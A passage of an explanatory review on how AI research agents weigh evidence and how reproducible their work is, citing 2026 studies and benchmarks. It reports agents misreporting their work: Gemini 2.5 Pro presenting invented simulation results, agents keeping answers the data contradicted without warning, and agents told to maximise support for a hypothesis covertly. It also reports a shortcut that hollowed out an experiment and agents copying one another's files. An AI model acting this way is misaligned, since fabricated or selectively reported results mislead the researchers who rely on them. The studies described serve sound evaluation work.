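The 68 percent is the share of traces with at least one ignored result, so a long trace counts even if the agent ignored only one. Some of these lapses are harmless. The rate was highest, at 82 percent, in domains with a known procedure, where the best agents did very well, and lowest, at 60 percent, in domains that require hypotheses. Other lapses clearly mattered. One agent asked for molecules that matched a formula and received a list of 20 that included the correct answer, but it then guessed structures one at a time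 without consulting the list.

The three base models also differed considerably:

| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one ignored result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A revision driven by refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude has the most traces with ignored evidence and also the most with revisions. It made more tool calls than the other two models, which gave it more results to overlook and more chances to revise. Ríos-García and colleagues say that the structure of the reasoning is similar across models, but the difference between 13 and 41 percent of traces with revisions is large, and the model with the higher rate also performed best.

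The team also replayed part of an earlier run and let the agent continue. On the ion and spectrum tasks, replaying the opening steps of a successful run did not help. Agents improved only when the replay covered all but the last step or two. After a similar replay of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12 percent of the time, which suggests that they rarely recovered from faulty reasoning. Some of that drop may have occurred because repeating a failed series of ion tests also uses up the sample.

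Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels, slightly more than they agreed with one another. But they seem to have judged only existing labels. Ignored evidence shows up as a missing arrow, so their review may not have caught arrows that were wrongly left out. The labelling model was told to leave out an arrow when in doubt, and it read the trace in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed results that the agent used much later. Both choices would make ignored evidence look more common than it was.

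Even perfect labels would describe only what the agent wrote. An agent can use a result without mentioning it, or cite one that did not influence its answer. The base models are also old now. One of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

### Wrong hypotheses and newer models

A user's wrong suggestion affects some newer models much more than others. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, and asked agents questions answerable only by searching these documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This lowered the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models by 42 and 43.5 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

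The documents were labelled, so the experimenters could see where each search went wrong. After the wrong suggestion, the smaller GPT-5.6 model was 55.5 percentage points less likely to find any document that contradicted the suggestion, so many of its errors began with what it searched for. Claude Haiku 4.5 found contradicting documents as often as before but still lost 15 percentage points of accuracy. More searching would help the GPT-5.6 model but is less likely to help Haiku, which already had the evidence in its results.

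Agents can also persist with an unproductive approach because their history shows effort already spent on it. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of either ten steps spent on a dead end or an equally long stretch of neutral work. Compared with the neutral record, the dead-end record made Opus 5 15 points less likely to switch to the productive approach, and the open model Qwen3-Next 63.5 points less likely.

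### Deleting and reversing the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether an agent's answer depends on the data by editing the data files and running the same agent again. This method doesn't require trusting the agent's trace.

The main test has 18 multiple-choice questions based on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. One question is which gene the researchers used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The answer that the data support is the gene with the highest value on a simple statistic, its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. That gene is PECAM1, which is also the official answer.

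Zhang and Li then made three more versions of the file:

| Version | Edit | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 |
| Shuffled | Cells and genes in a new order, samples renamed | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None |
| Reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 |

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. The shuffled version is a control. Across the 18 questions, it changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did, so changes in their answers on the other versions are unlikely to be due to chance.

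An answer has evidence grounding if it changes appropriately when its evidence disappears or reverses. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet three conditions together:

EGA = P[ correct on the original, and (different answer or a warning on the withdrawn version), and the newly supported answer on the reversed version ]

A warning means that the agent states that the data do not support an answer. Sixteen sets of runs on the tendon question gave these results:

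| Agent | Sets of runs | Withdrawn version | Reversed version | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, with a warning | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | PECAM1, no warning | PAX7 | No |
| All others | 11 | PECAM1, no warning | PECAM1 | No |

All 16 answered correctly on the original file, so ordinary accuracy is 100 percent, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16, or 19 percent. On the withdrawn version, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the file did not contain PECAM1 and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

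Across all 18 questions, every model's grounded score is more than a third lower than its ordinary accuracy:

| Base model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| Average of the Claude models | 95% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
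| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The middle column explains much of the rest of the table. Given only the question and some background, the Claude models answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, so access to the data added only 12 percentage points. Haiku, the least accurate of the five, had the highest grounded score. Part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after the data were withdrawn but didn't say that anything was missing. If the measure requires an explicit warning, every agent scores between 17 and 28 percent.

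The test's format partly explains the low scores on withdrawn data. Agents had to pick one of four options, and choosing PECAM1 by elimination is sensible when the other three are well-known markers of other cell types. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57 percent of the runs on withdrawn data and never on the original data. They chose the official answer in 31 percent of the runs on withdrawn data, down from 77 percent.

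The format cannot explain the results on reversed data, because those files do support one of the options. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent.

In ten questions involving gene names, Zhang and Li replaced each name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the question. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to chance, while accuracy with data fell only from 94 to 91 percent. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 percent. The agents were therefore able to analyse the data, and they followed it much more often when they could not rely on a remembered answer. Hiding the names also removes other cues, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

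### Why a single run is not enough

The trace of a single run cannot show whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence. Two agents could produce identical traces on the original tendon file, each calculating the statistic, reporting it and answering PECAM1. If the values had been swapped, one would have answered PAX7 and the other would still have answered PECAM1. Telling the two agents apart requires at least one more run, with different evidence. Zhang and Li give this argument as a formal proof.

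Automated judges have the same problem. When a language model graded the agents' traces against the official answers, it nearly always scored runs that ignored the reversed evidence higher than runs that followed it. Telling the judge to grade whether the analysis supported the answer largely fixed this, but Zhang and Li could confirm the improvement only because they already had the edited files.

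The estimates are rough because they rest on 18 questions. A simple statistic can settle only 22 of the full benchmark's 193 questions, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence in 59 percent of runs, with a plausible range of 39 to 80 percent.

The questions also concern published findings that a model may remember, whereas real research looks for answers nobody has published. The version with hidden gene names may therefore better indicate how an agent behaves on an unfamiliar problem, though about three in ten answers in that version still did not meet the standard. Most research, however, involves some familiar material, as when an agent studying a new disease encounters many well-known genes.

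### When to distrust the data

A biologist who opened the reversed tendon file would probably not conclude that PAX7 marks endothelial cells. PAX7 is a well-known marker of muscle stem cells, and a mix-up in the file would be a much likelier explanation. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, writes the general rule in terms of odds:

log(odds after the data) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(odds before the data)

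The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the data are under the new hypothesis than under the old one. Suppose that, before seeing the file, the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of PECAM1, and that one file in 1,000 has swapped columns. If PECAM1 is the true marker, only such an error could produce this pattern, so the data are about 1,000 times as probable under PAX7. In base-10 logarithms, the odds for PAX7 move from −4 to −4 + 3 = −1, which still favours PECAM1 by 10 to 1. If a second laboratory's independent file shows the same pattern, adding another 3 brings the total to +2, or 100 to 1 in favour of PAX7.

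On these invented numbers, an agent that kept PECAM1 after one file would be right. In another of Zhang and Li's reversed files, the gene for rhodopsin, a pigment in the eye's rod cells, appeared far more active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. The diagnosis was correct, because Zhang and Li had moved the values. The agents' answers to the tendon question are also partly defensible, because the question is about which marker "was used", and editing a file does not change what the original researchers did.

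This defence applies to only some of the failures. An agent that distrusts a file should say so and suggest how to check it, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with the data. Some of the reversals were also biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, and agents followed these only slightly more often, in 67 percent of runs. The agents were at least fairly candid when asked directly. Only 13 percent of the runs that kept the original answer on reversed data claimed that the data fully supported it.

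Chauhan tested the same conflict with physical laws. An agent received measurements from simulated worlds in which a familiar law was slightly altered. In one world, gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. Four of five runs recovered the altered exponent. In one of these runs, the agent noticed that the orbit itself was slowly turning, which an inverse-square law does not allow for a single orbiting body.

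Agents did worse on drag. The true exponent was 1.6, and in one run the agent's own fit gave about 1.54, but it chose the familiar linear law because it was simpler. That law predicted new trajectories well enough to pass the test. All five laws that agents proposed for drag passed, although only one had the right form. A wrong law can therefore pass a fair test if the test doesn't distinguish it from the right one. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, nearly all with altered laws, so these are examples and can't be used to estimate rates.

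### Bayes' rule on request

Despite these failures, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models can largely handle evidence. The researchers invented worlds of fictional proteins and gave the models everything that Bayes' rule requires: a list of possible proteins, a probability for each, and the distribution of measurements to expect from each. The models then received measurements and had to calculate the new probabilities, called the posterior.

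In one case, four proteins are equally likely before a measurement returns −1.47. The probability density of this value is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Xylocorein's new probability is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. The open model Gemma 4 31B gave this figure when it could write out its reasoning first. When it had to answer immediately, it gave 0.643, which still favors Xylocorein but is too low.

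In a harder version, the measurements depend on hidden properties in a way that no formula can solve, so the answer requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. When it could not run code, it wrote as though it had run the simulation and reported invented results, giving one protein a probability of 85 percent when the true value was 26 percent. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came within 1.5 percentage points of the true probability for all four proteins.

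These results differ from the earlier ones partly because the models differ. GPT-4o, for example, lacks the built-in reasoning mode that made such a difference here. But Zhang and Li tested newer models than Filbry and colleagues did, and those newer models still kept answers that the data contradicted.

The more important difference is in the task. Filbry and colleagues told the models which hypotheses to consider, which measurement mattered and when to update. In open research, before an agent can calculate anything, it has to notice for itself that a result bears on something it assumed 20 steps ago, think of an alternative, and estimate how probable the result would be under each explanation. The agent with the list of 20 molecules could have done the arithmetic to narrow it down, but it never treated the list as evidence.

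Other experiments fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol adopted a wrong answer 45.5 percentage points more often when a document supporting it came first in the search results than when the correct document did. When Xiao and Yu gave it all the documents in full at the start, the order made no difference, though that version of the task was also easier in other ways. Models also seem to have little trouble simply restating data that contradict their prior knowledge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the main automated judge rated texts written from such data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale.

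An agent may recognise the right alternative explanation and still not act on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that created artificial data about slipping, found that no model exceeded 85 percent accuracy on it, and claimed to have refuted the hypothesis. In its discussion, the agent raised the correct explanation, that the artificial data were harder than real data, but dismissed it with irrelevant comparisons. An earlier version of its data, with larger slips, had allowed 100 percent accuracy.

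An agent could instead keep a list of its hypotheses and their probabilities, and update it after every result. Agents tend not to do this unprompted. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with only a planning step never stated a belief and then updated it. Filbry and colleagues recommend such a list, partly because models often gave contradictory probabilities in separate conversations but mostly consistent ones within a single conversation. A long project resembles a series of separate conversations because the scaffold keeps shortening the history.

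### Hypotheses that a computer can run

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes failed predictions hard to overlook by expressing each of the agent's hypotheses as a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each quantity depends on others and on chance. If one equation makes the activity of gene B twice that of gene A, the model predicts what will happen to B when an experimenter switches A off, whereas a sentence such as "A influences B" predicts much less.

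EvoSCM keeps several competing models and repeats this cycle:

1. The agent looks for an experiment on which the models disagree most.
2. It records each model's prediction before the experiment.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and writes correction rules, which describe what a failed model has to account for.
4. It revises the models according to these rules. It can adjust a number, change an equation, add or remove a causal link, or introduce a hidden factor.
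5. It checks each revised model against all earlier results and discards any that no longer fit.

Recording the predictions first prevents the agent from deciding afterwards that it had expected the result. The last step rules out any revision that explains the newest result but no longer explains older ones. The agent can also make broader revisions than Adam, whose fixed model of metabolism could not include the kinase explanation.

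In one simulated world, the hidden law was a force that fades with distance faster than an ordinary electric force. By round 9, the agent had modeled acceleration as proportional to 1/r. This model predicted too strong a force at medium distances, and by round 30 the agent had added a factor that weakens the force further as distance grows. Errors remained at very short range. By round 59, the agent had replaced r with √(r² + ε²), which stops the force from growing without limit as r approaches zero. The model then matched the true law.

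With the same base models, EvoSCM did far better than the basic agents:

| Test | Measure | Basic agent | EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 worlds with unfamiliar physics (GPT-5.5) | Solved in a single attempt | 7% | 56% |
| 45 networks of genes (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Entire network correct | 19% | 77% |

The full method tested by Zhao and colleagues had the highest success rate on all 14 materials-design tasks. These gains come from the scaffold, so it is hard to argue that scaffolds barely matter. Zhao and colleagues measured results and did not label traces as Ríos-García and colleagues did, but they also found that each experiment reduced uncertainty about the correct model more when the agent used the full method.

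Removing parts of EvoSCM shows which ones matter. On the physics test, judges scored the full system's explanations at 75 percent on average and the basic agent's at 52 percent. When EvoSCM wrote its hypotheses as ordinary text instead of equations, the score fell to 48 percent, so keeping a list of hypotheses in prose was no better than the basic agent, at least in this test. The score fell to 47 percent with experiments chosen at random and to 63 percent with one hypothesis instead of several. Letting the agent revise its models freely, instead of limiting it to set types of revision, lowered the score by only about 4 points.

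Zhao and colleagues have tried EvoSCM only in simulations, where equations generate the data and the measurements are not mislabeled or misread. In a real laboratory, the rule that a model must fit all earlier results could lead the agent to discard the correct model because it did not fit a faulty measurement. The agent would treat a tendon file with two swapped columns, or a diffraction pattern misread as A-Lab's were, like any other earlier result.

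## Repeating a run, an analysis and a finding

Suppose an agent analyses survey data, finds that a training scheme raised wages, and publishes its code. Another group could rerun the code, give the same agent the same task, or survey new people. Scientists might describe any of these as reproducing the result, but each can succeed while the others fail.

Rerunning the saved code tests computational reproducibility, or whether the same data and code give the same numbers. Repeating the task tests rerun stability, or how often the agent reaches the same outcome. Replication tests the finding itself, in this case with a new survey. If the code counted missing wages as zero, it would give the same wrong number every time, and an agent that always made this mistake would be perfectly stable. An agent might also detect a real effect in only one run out of ten, even though the effect would still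 be there in the new survey.

The meaning of "reproducibility" varies between fields. A report by the US National Academies uses the term only for computational reproducibility, whereas Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, use it for new experiments on the same type of cell.

| | What people must keep | Predictive model | Scripted robot | Research agent |
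|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun stability | Model, software, full input, tool outputs | Nearly identical outputs | Same steps, slightly different materials | Varies, so someone has to measure it |
| Computational reproducibility | Data, code, software versions, random seeds | Yes, with saved weights and inputs | Yes, for the analysis of saved readings | Yes, for the saved code, even without the agent |
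| Replication | A precise claim and a method others can follow | New measurements can test its predictions | Another laboratory can run the protocol | Depends on the claim and method it leaves behind |

Even the older systems are not perfectly repeatable, and an agent can also take different steps from one run to the next. AlphaFold's alignments can change when the sequence databases grow. A robot can repeat its movements exactly and still get a different result, as happened when Ginkgo's laboratory ran copies of GPT-5's recipes.

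### Why two runs diverge

A base model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a small difference in this draw can lead to larger ones. Suppose an agent is choosing a statistical method, and the words "linear" and "logistic" are about equally probable. If one run draws "linear" and the next "logistic", the two runs fit different models, get different results and may then test different hypotheses.

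The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so software can repeat them exactly by starting the generator from the same state. It can also avoid drawing by setting the temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable tokens, to zero. It then always picks the most probable token.

Neither remedy is complete, because the probabilities can shift slightly between runs. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, but 1,001 when it adds the two small numbers first. Companies that host models process many users' requests in batches, and a batch's make-up can affect such sums. For this reason, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tests models under 12 different runtime configurations even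 when the models always choose the most probable token.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these shifts are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If the software draws the number 0.501 and picks "linear" when the draw is below that word's probability, a shift from 0.500 to 0.503 changes the choice. A shift from 0.990 to 0.993 would change it only if the draw fell between those two values, and the word was nearly certain to be picked anyway.

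Other differences come from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list what people would have to control for each:

| Source of variation | Example | What to freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A different word at a close call | Model, input, settings and state of the random-number generator |
| Serving | New batch size, hardware or model version | Hardware, numerical routines, batching and version |
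| Context | The scaffold retrieves a different note | The complete text sent to the model |
| Scaffold | A timeout triggers a second attempt | Software versions, rules and timing |
| Tools and web | A page or database has changed | Recorded copies of every result |

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot control how the company serves it. The company may update or retire the model, and outsiders can then no longer rerun the agent. With an open model, researchers can keep a copy of the weights.

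Rare divergences add up over a long project. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of sending the run in a new direction, only about 37 percent of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) will stay on the original path.

### Five runs at 60 percent

A different path would matter little if it led to the same answer. To find out whether it does, researchers give an agent the same task several times. If each of k runs succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

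P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(every run succeeds) = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.4⁵), but only an 8 percent chance of succeeding in all five (0.6⁵). For a 90 percent chance of succeeding in all five, it would need a success rate of about 98 percent per run.

Which figure matters depends on whether there is a way to recognise a success. AlphaEvolve has an evaluator that identifies good programs, so one good program among many failures is enough. A chemist who receives five reports identifying five different compounds has no such evaluator and may have to do the work the agent was supposed to save.

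An average over many tasks can also mislead. An agent that always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40 averages 60 percent too, but it will solve a randomly chosen task in all five attempts 60 percent of the time. Developers therefore need to repeat each task rather than rely on a single average.

Ríos-García and colleagues, who studied how agents handle evidence, measured the chance that every repeated run of a task succeeds. On tasks that require agents to form and test hypotheses, this chance fell below 10 percent by the fourth run. If all these tasks were equally hard, that would mean a success rate below 56 percent per run. For identifying ions and working out molecular structures, the chance fell below 5 percent within four to six runs. The runs used a temperature of 0.7, a setting meant to add some variation. Newer models probably succeed more often, but the gap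 between succeeding once and succeeding every time closes only when the success rate per run is very close to 100 percent.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Two runs of a data analysis can produce different results even if neither contains an error. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three questions, each with its own dataset: whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether ideology and policy views are more closely linked among people who watch more television news. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate, but the agents decided how to clean the data, what to control for and which statistical model to use.

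The team carried out 4,946 runs with four base models. An AI auditor read each run's full trace and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, which left 3,303. The remaining runs still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. Human analysts also disagree. When 29 teams analysed the referee data in an earlier study, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

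Bertran and colleagues could do something that is hard with human teams, which is to change the analysts' attitude and keep everything else the same. They wrote five versions of the instructions:

| Instructions to the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Find the strongest defensible support for it | 53% |
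| Maximise the support by any means, and do not mention this | 57% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the first and last versions of the instructions by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The large shifts came from telling the agent to search for a favourable analysis, while telling it just that the hypothesis was true or false made a modest difference. Rejecting faulty runs narrowed the differences between instructions but did not remove them, because an agent that searches hard enough can also find a favourable analysis that breaks no rules.

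Base models given the same instructions could also differ substantially in how often their analyses supported the hypothesis, especially on the referee and programming data. The auditor rejected 18 percent of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48 percent of those by Qwen3 Coder. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may have been biased toward analyses like its own.

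Selective reporting is easy when an analysis takes little effort to rerun. If 30 percent of acceptable analyses support a hypothesis, ten independent runs will include at least one supportive analysis with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. A researcher could publish that one and delete the rest, and its code would still reproduce the published result. Bertran and colleagues want researchers who use agents to publish their exact prompts and report results from a range of reasonable analyses.

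A few choices in the analysis can cause most of the disagreement between agents. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. For the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. The choice to measure volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95 percent of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. The two measures can differ because dollar volume rises with the fund's price even if people trade the same number of shares.

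The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents, which left their disagreement almost unchanged. Showing them the five top-rated reports reduced the disagreement sharply, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement from imitation would look like stability in a rerun test, but it doesn't show that the shared method is right. In trial runs, some agents had found and copied one another's output files, so the team had to isolate the agents.

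Gao and Xiao then examined ten published studies, mostly in information systems and finance. Their agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten. Other agents listed alternative ways to do each analysis, rejected the invalid ones and ran the rest. The share of valid analyses that kept both the published direction and statistical significance ranged from 0 to 78 percent, so some of the papers' conclusions depended on choices that the papers did not discuss. These percentages depend on which alternatives the agents considered valid, and human specialists might have judged them differently.

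### Rebuilding results from a description

The agents in that study had the original authors' code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, tested whether agents could reproduce results without it. The team chose 48 papers in economics and political science whose results people had already reproduced with the original code. One language model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the data and the empty tables, and wrote new code to fill them in. It never saw the paper, because in early versions of the test agents often copied the published results.

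Across seven combinations of base model and scaffold, the agents' regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity is associated with another, had the same sign as the originals in 78 to 91 percent of cases. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 percent of the time. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, more than 80 percent of the coefficients also fell within the original's 95 percent confidence interval.

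These percentages leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best agent produced 81 percent of the coefficients in the papers, so it got the right sign for about 74 percent of the total. The same base model in another scaffold, SWE-Agent, got the right sign for only 78 percent of the coefficients it produced. OpenCode used more than twice as much text as SWE-Agent and took 35 minutes per paper instead of eight, so some of its advantage came from extra work.

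Kohler and colleagues then had another agent compare the new code with the original and trace the cause of each discrepancy in the weaker tables. Most often, the paper had described the method incompletely or incorrectly. Errors by the agent that wrote the new code came second, though the best agents made fewer of them. Missing data and mistakes in extracting the methods caused other discrepancies.

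In one paper, the data used a number for each political party, but the text did not specify which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code assumed it was 100 and got the wrong result. OpenCode correctly assumed it was 200. The paper was at fault in both cases, but a correct guess hides the omission, so the count of "paper errors" depends partly on how well an agent guesses.

The researchers repeated the whole process for 20 papers, running each of two agents three times per paper. They graded each table from A to F, and for more than 80 percent of tables the grades differed by at most one step. Individual coefficients were much less stable, with about half differing by a statistically significant amount between runs. This level of stability may be enough to check whether a paper's main pattern holds, but not to rely on a particular coefficient.

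### Testing claims on new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) sets agents the harder task of replication. It uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. Twenty had met the criteria for a successful replication, generally a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and 19 had not. An agent that trusts every published paper would therefore do badly, as it would not on a test made up only of results that hold.

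The agent extracts the details of the original study, searches the web for new data, writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim holds up. If the search fails, the agent can still continue, because the researchers supply the new data for the later stages. Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) explains that agents must commit to a plan before the analysis, as careful human researchers do. The benchmark has 3,128 checkpoints, so it shows where an attempt went wrong:

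| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details (score out of 100) | 58 | 63 | 61 | 64 |
| Finding at least one source of the new data | 58% | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Finding all the sources | 11% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Planning (score out of 100) | 77 | 69 | 84 | 79 |
| Running the analysis (score out of 100) | 80 | 69 | 95 | 95 |
| Interpreting the output (score out of 100) | 82 | 87 | 95 | 91 |
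| Correct verdict on the claim | 62% | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Finding data was the weakest stage. GPT-5 found everything it needed for only three of the 19 studies whose new data were on the web. It ran analyses very well but reached the wrong verdict on nine of 39 claims. Always answering "it replicates" would have been right for 20 of the 39, or 51 percent. With so few claims, GPT-5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 87 percent. All four models are now well behind the best.

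Some of the wrong verdicts came from translating code. The agents in the table had to convert the human teams' programs into Python, which made the programs easier to run but sometimes changed the numbers. GPT-5 also agreed less with the human teams' verdicts when it had to write the code itself. It explored the data more and wrote better plans, but had to recreate the method from the description. Nguyen and colleagues classify leaving out a required variable or following a different procedure as an implementation error. A program with such an error can run without any warning, so a high score for running the analysis is weak evidence that the agent ran the right analysis.

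### Faraday

Most agents in these tests use general-purpose models. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Faraday, specifically to repeat published experiments. Faraday has 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It decides what to investigate and gives programming work to a much larger model, GPT-5.5.

Each of the 310 tasks removes one results figure from one of 100 papers on machine learning or its use in science. The agent has an hour and a fraction of one graphics processor to run an experiment and recreate the figure. The original researchers often had far more time and computing power, so the agent has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim. In the terms used here, the tasks fall between computational reproducibility and replication, because the agent writes its own code and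 often runs a different experiment.

An AI judge, which can see the original figure and run the agent's code, scores each attempt. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of the machine-learning tasks, the group it had trained on, and on 60 percent of the scientific tasks, which it had not trained on. Its average score on the scientific tasks was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's.

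The largest differences came from shortcuts. One paper describes an agent that learns skills in a computer game and uses them on new tasks. Faraday ran the learning phase, but Claude gave its version a ready-made library of skills, so its figure could not show whether the agent had learned anything. In another task, GPT-5.5 suggested building a small network by hand because training had failed, and Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Faraday also repeated one of GNoME's experiments, running each training set size five times and reporting the spread, while GPT-5.5 alone ran each size once in its best attempt.

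These are agent errors, because the paper describes the step that the agent skipped. Runs can also fail because the paper leaves out details or because of the time limit. If a small version of an experiment shows no effect, the original claim may be wrong, or the effect may appear only at full scale. All the agents scored lower on recent papers, perhaps because their experiments use more computing power and the base models' training data contained less about these papers.

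The judge is the weak point of the evidence. Falck and colleagues measured its agreement with human rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The judge scored 0.19, meaning that it and a human put about 60 percent of pairs in the same order. Two humans compared with each other scored 0.30, or 65 percent of pairs. The tasks were unusually contentious because the researchers had picked ones on which two versions of the judge disagreed. Even so, a 6 percent lead is small for such a judge to establish.

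People preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases where the judge had already given Faraday a large advantage. These cases confirm some of Faraday's best results but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, don't show which agent people would prefer on average.

### Eve and the breast-cancer literature

Repeating a laboratory finding requires new cells as well as new code. Before automation, attempts to do this often failed. According to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, efforts at Bayer and Amgen reproduced 11 percent of important findings in one case and 25 percent in the other. Neither company published its methods or data, so these figures can't be checked.

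Roper and colleagues used the robot Eve to test published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in breast cancer. Software extracted almost 36,000 such claims from 12,260 papers, and the researchers selected 74. Two teams tested these months apart in the same laboratory, using slightly different protocols and two standard lines of breast-cancer cells. Eve did not choose the experiments this time, and people did part of the work.

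For 43 of the 74 statements, at least one team found a statistically significant effect in at least one cell line. Roper and colleagues call these statements repeatable, whichever direction the effect went. One paper had reported that resveratrol, a compound found in plants, increases the activity of the gene PTEN, but Eve found a decrease in both cell lines. Each statement also had up to four chances to pass, from two teams and two cell lines. If those tests were independent, chance alone could make as many as 14 statements pass on average.

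The direction matched the published claim in 22 cases, six in the same cell line as the original experiment and 16 in a different one. One statement is counted in both groups because it held in both. Roper and colleagues point out that a failure does not prove the paper wrong, because cell lines change over time and the original protocol may have differed. Published descriptions of experiments are often too incomplete for a person to follow, let alone a robot. Roper and colleagues limited the project to one kind of claim so that they could test every statement with a single standard protocol.

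A machine protocol removes some of that ambiguity, and Roper and colleagues expect automated laboratories to share protocols as programmers share code. But a protocol still cannot specify every condition in the lab. Berkeley Lab attributes conflicting results to invisible differences in the environment and how people handle materials, and its researchers have tried to reduce these differences with standardised growth devices called EcoFABs.

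The evidence for discoveries made by agents is mostly at an earlier stage. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes ideas from Co-Scientist and Robin as holding up in preliminary laboratory experiments. The later tests of Robin's proposals in human cells came from Rodriques and colleagues, who built Robin, and the team that confirmed Kosmos's finding about solar cells had produced the original data. These checks provide some support, especially the new experiments, but they are weaker evidence than the same result from a laboratory that followed the protocol and had no connection to the project.

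### What people can freeze

An agent's finished work can be as reproducible as a human researcher's, even if the agent behaves differently each time it runs. If a team archives the data, code and software versions, other people can recalculate the numbers long after a company has retired the base model. If the team also publishes the exact machine protocol, another laboratory can test the finding on its own samples.

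The steps an agent took to produce its work are much harder to repeat than the work itself. A team can record and replay every web page and tool output, but this repeats only one run and doesn't show how often the agent would take the same steps. To estimate how often, the team has to run the agent many times and report every outcome, including the failures.

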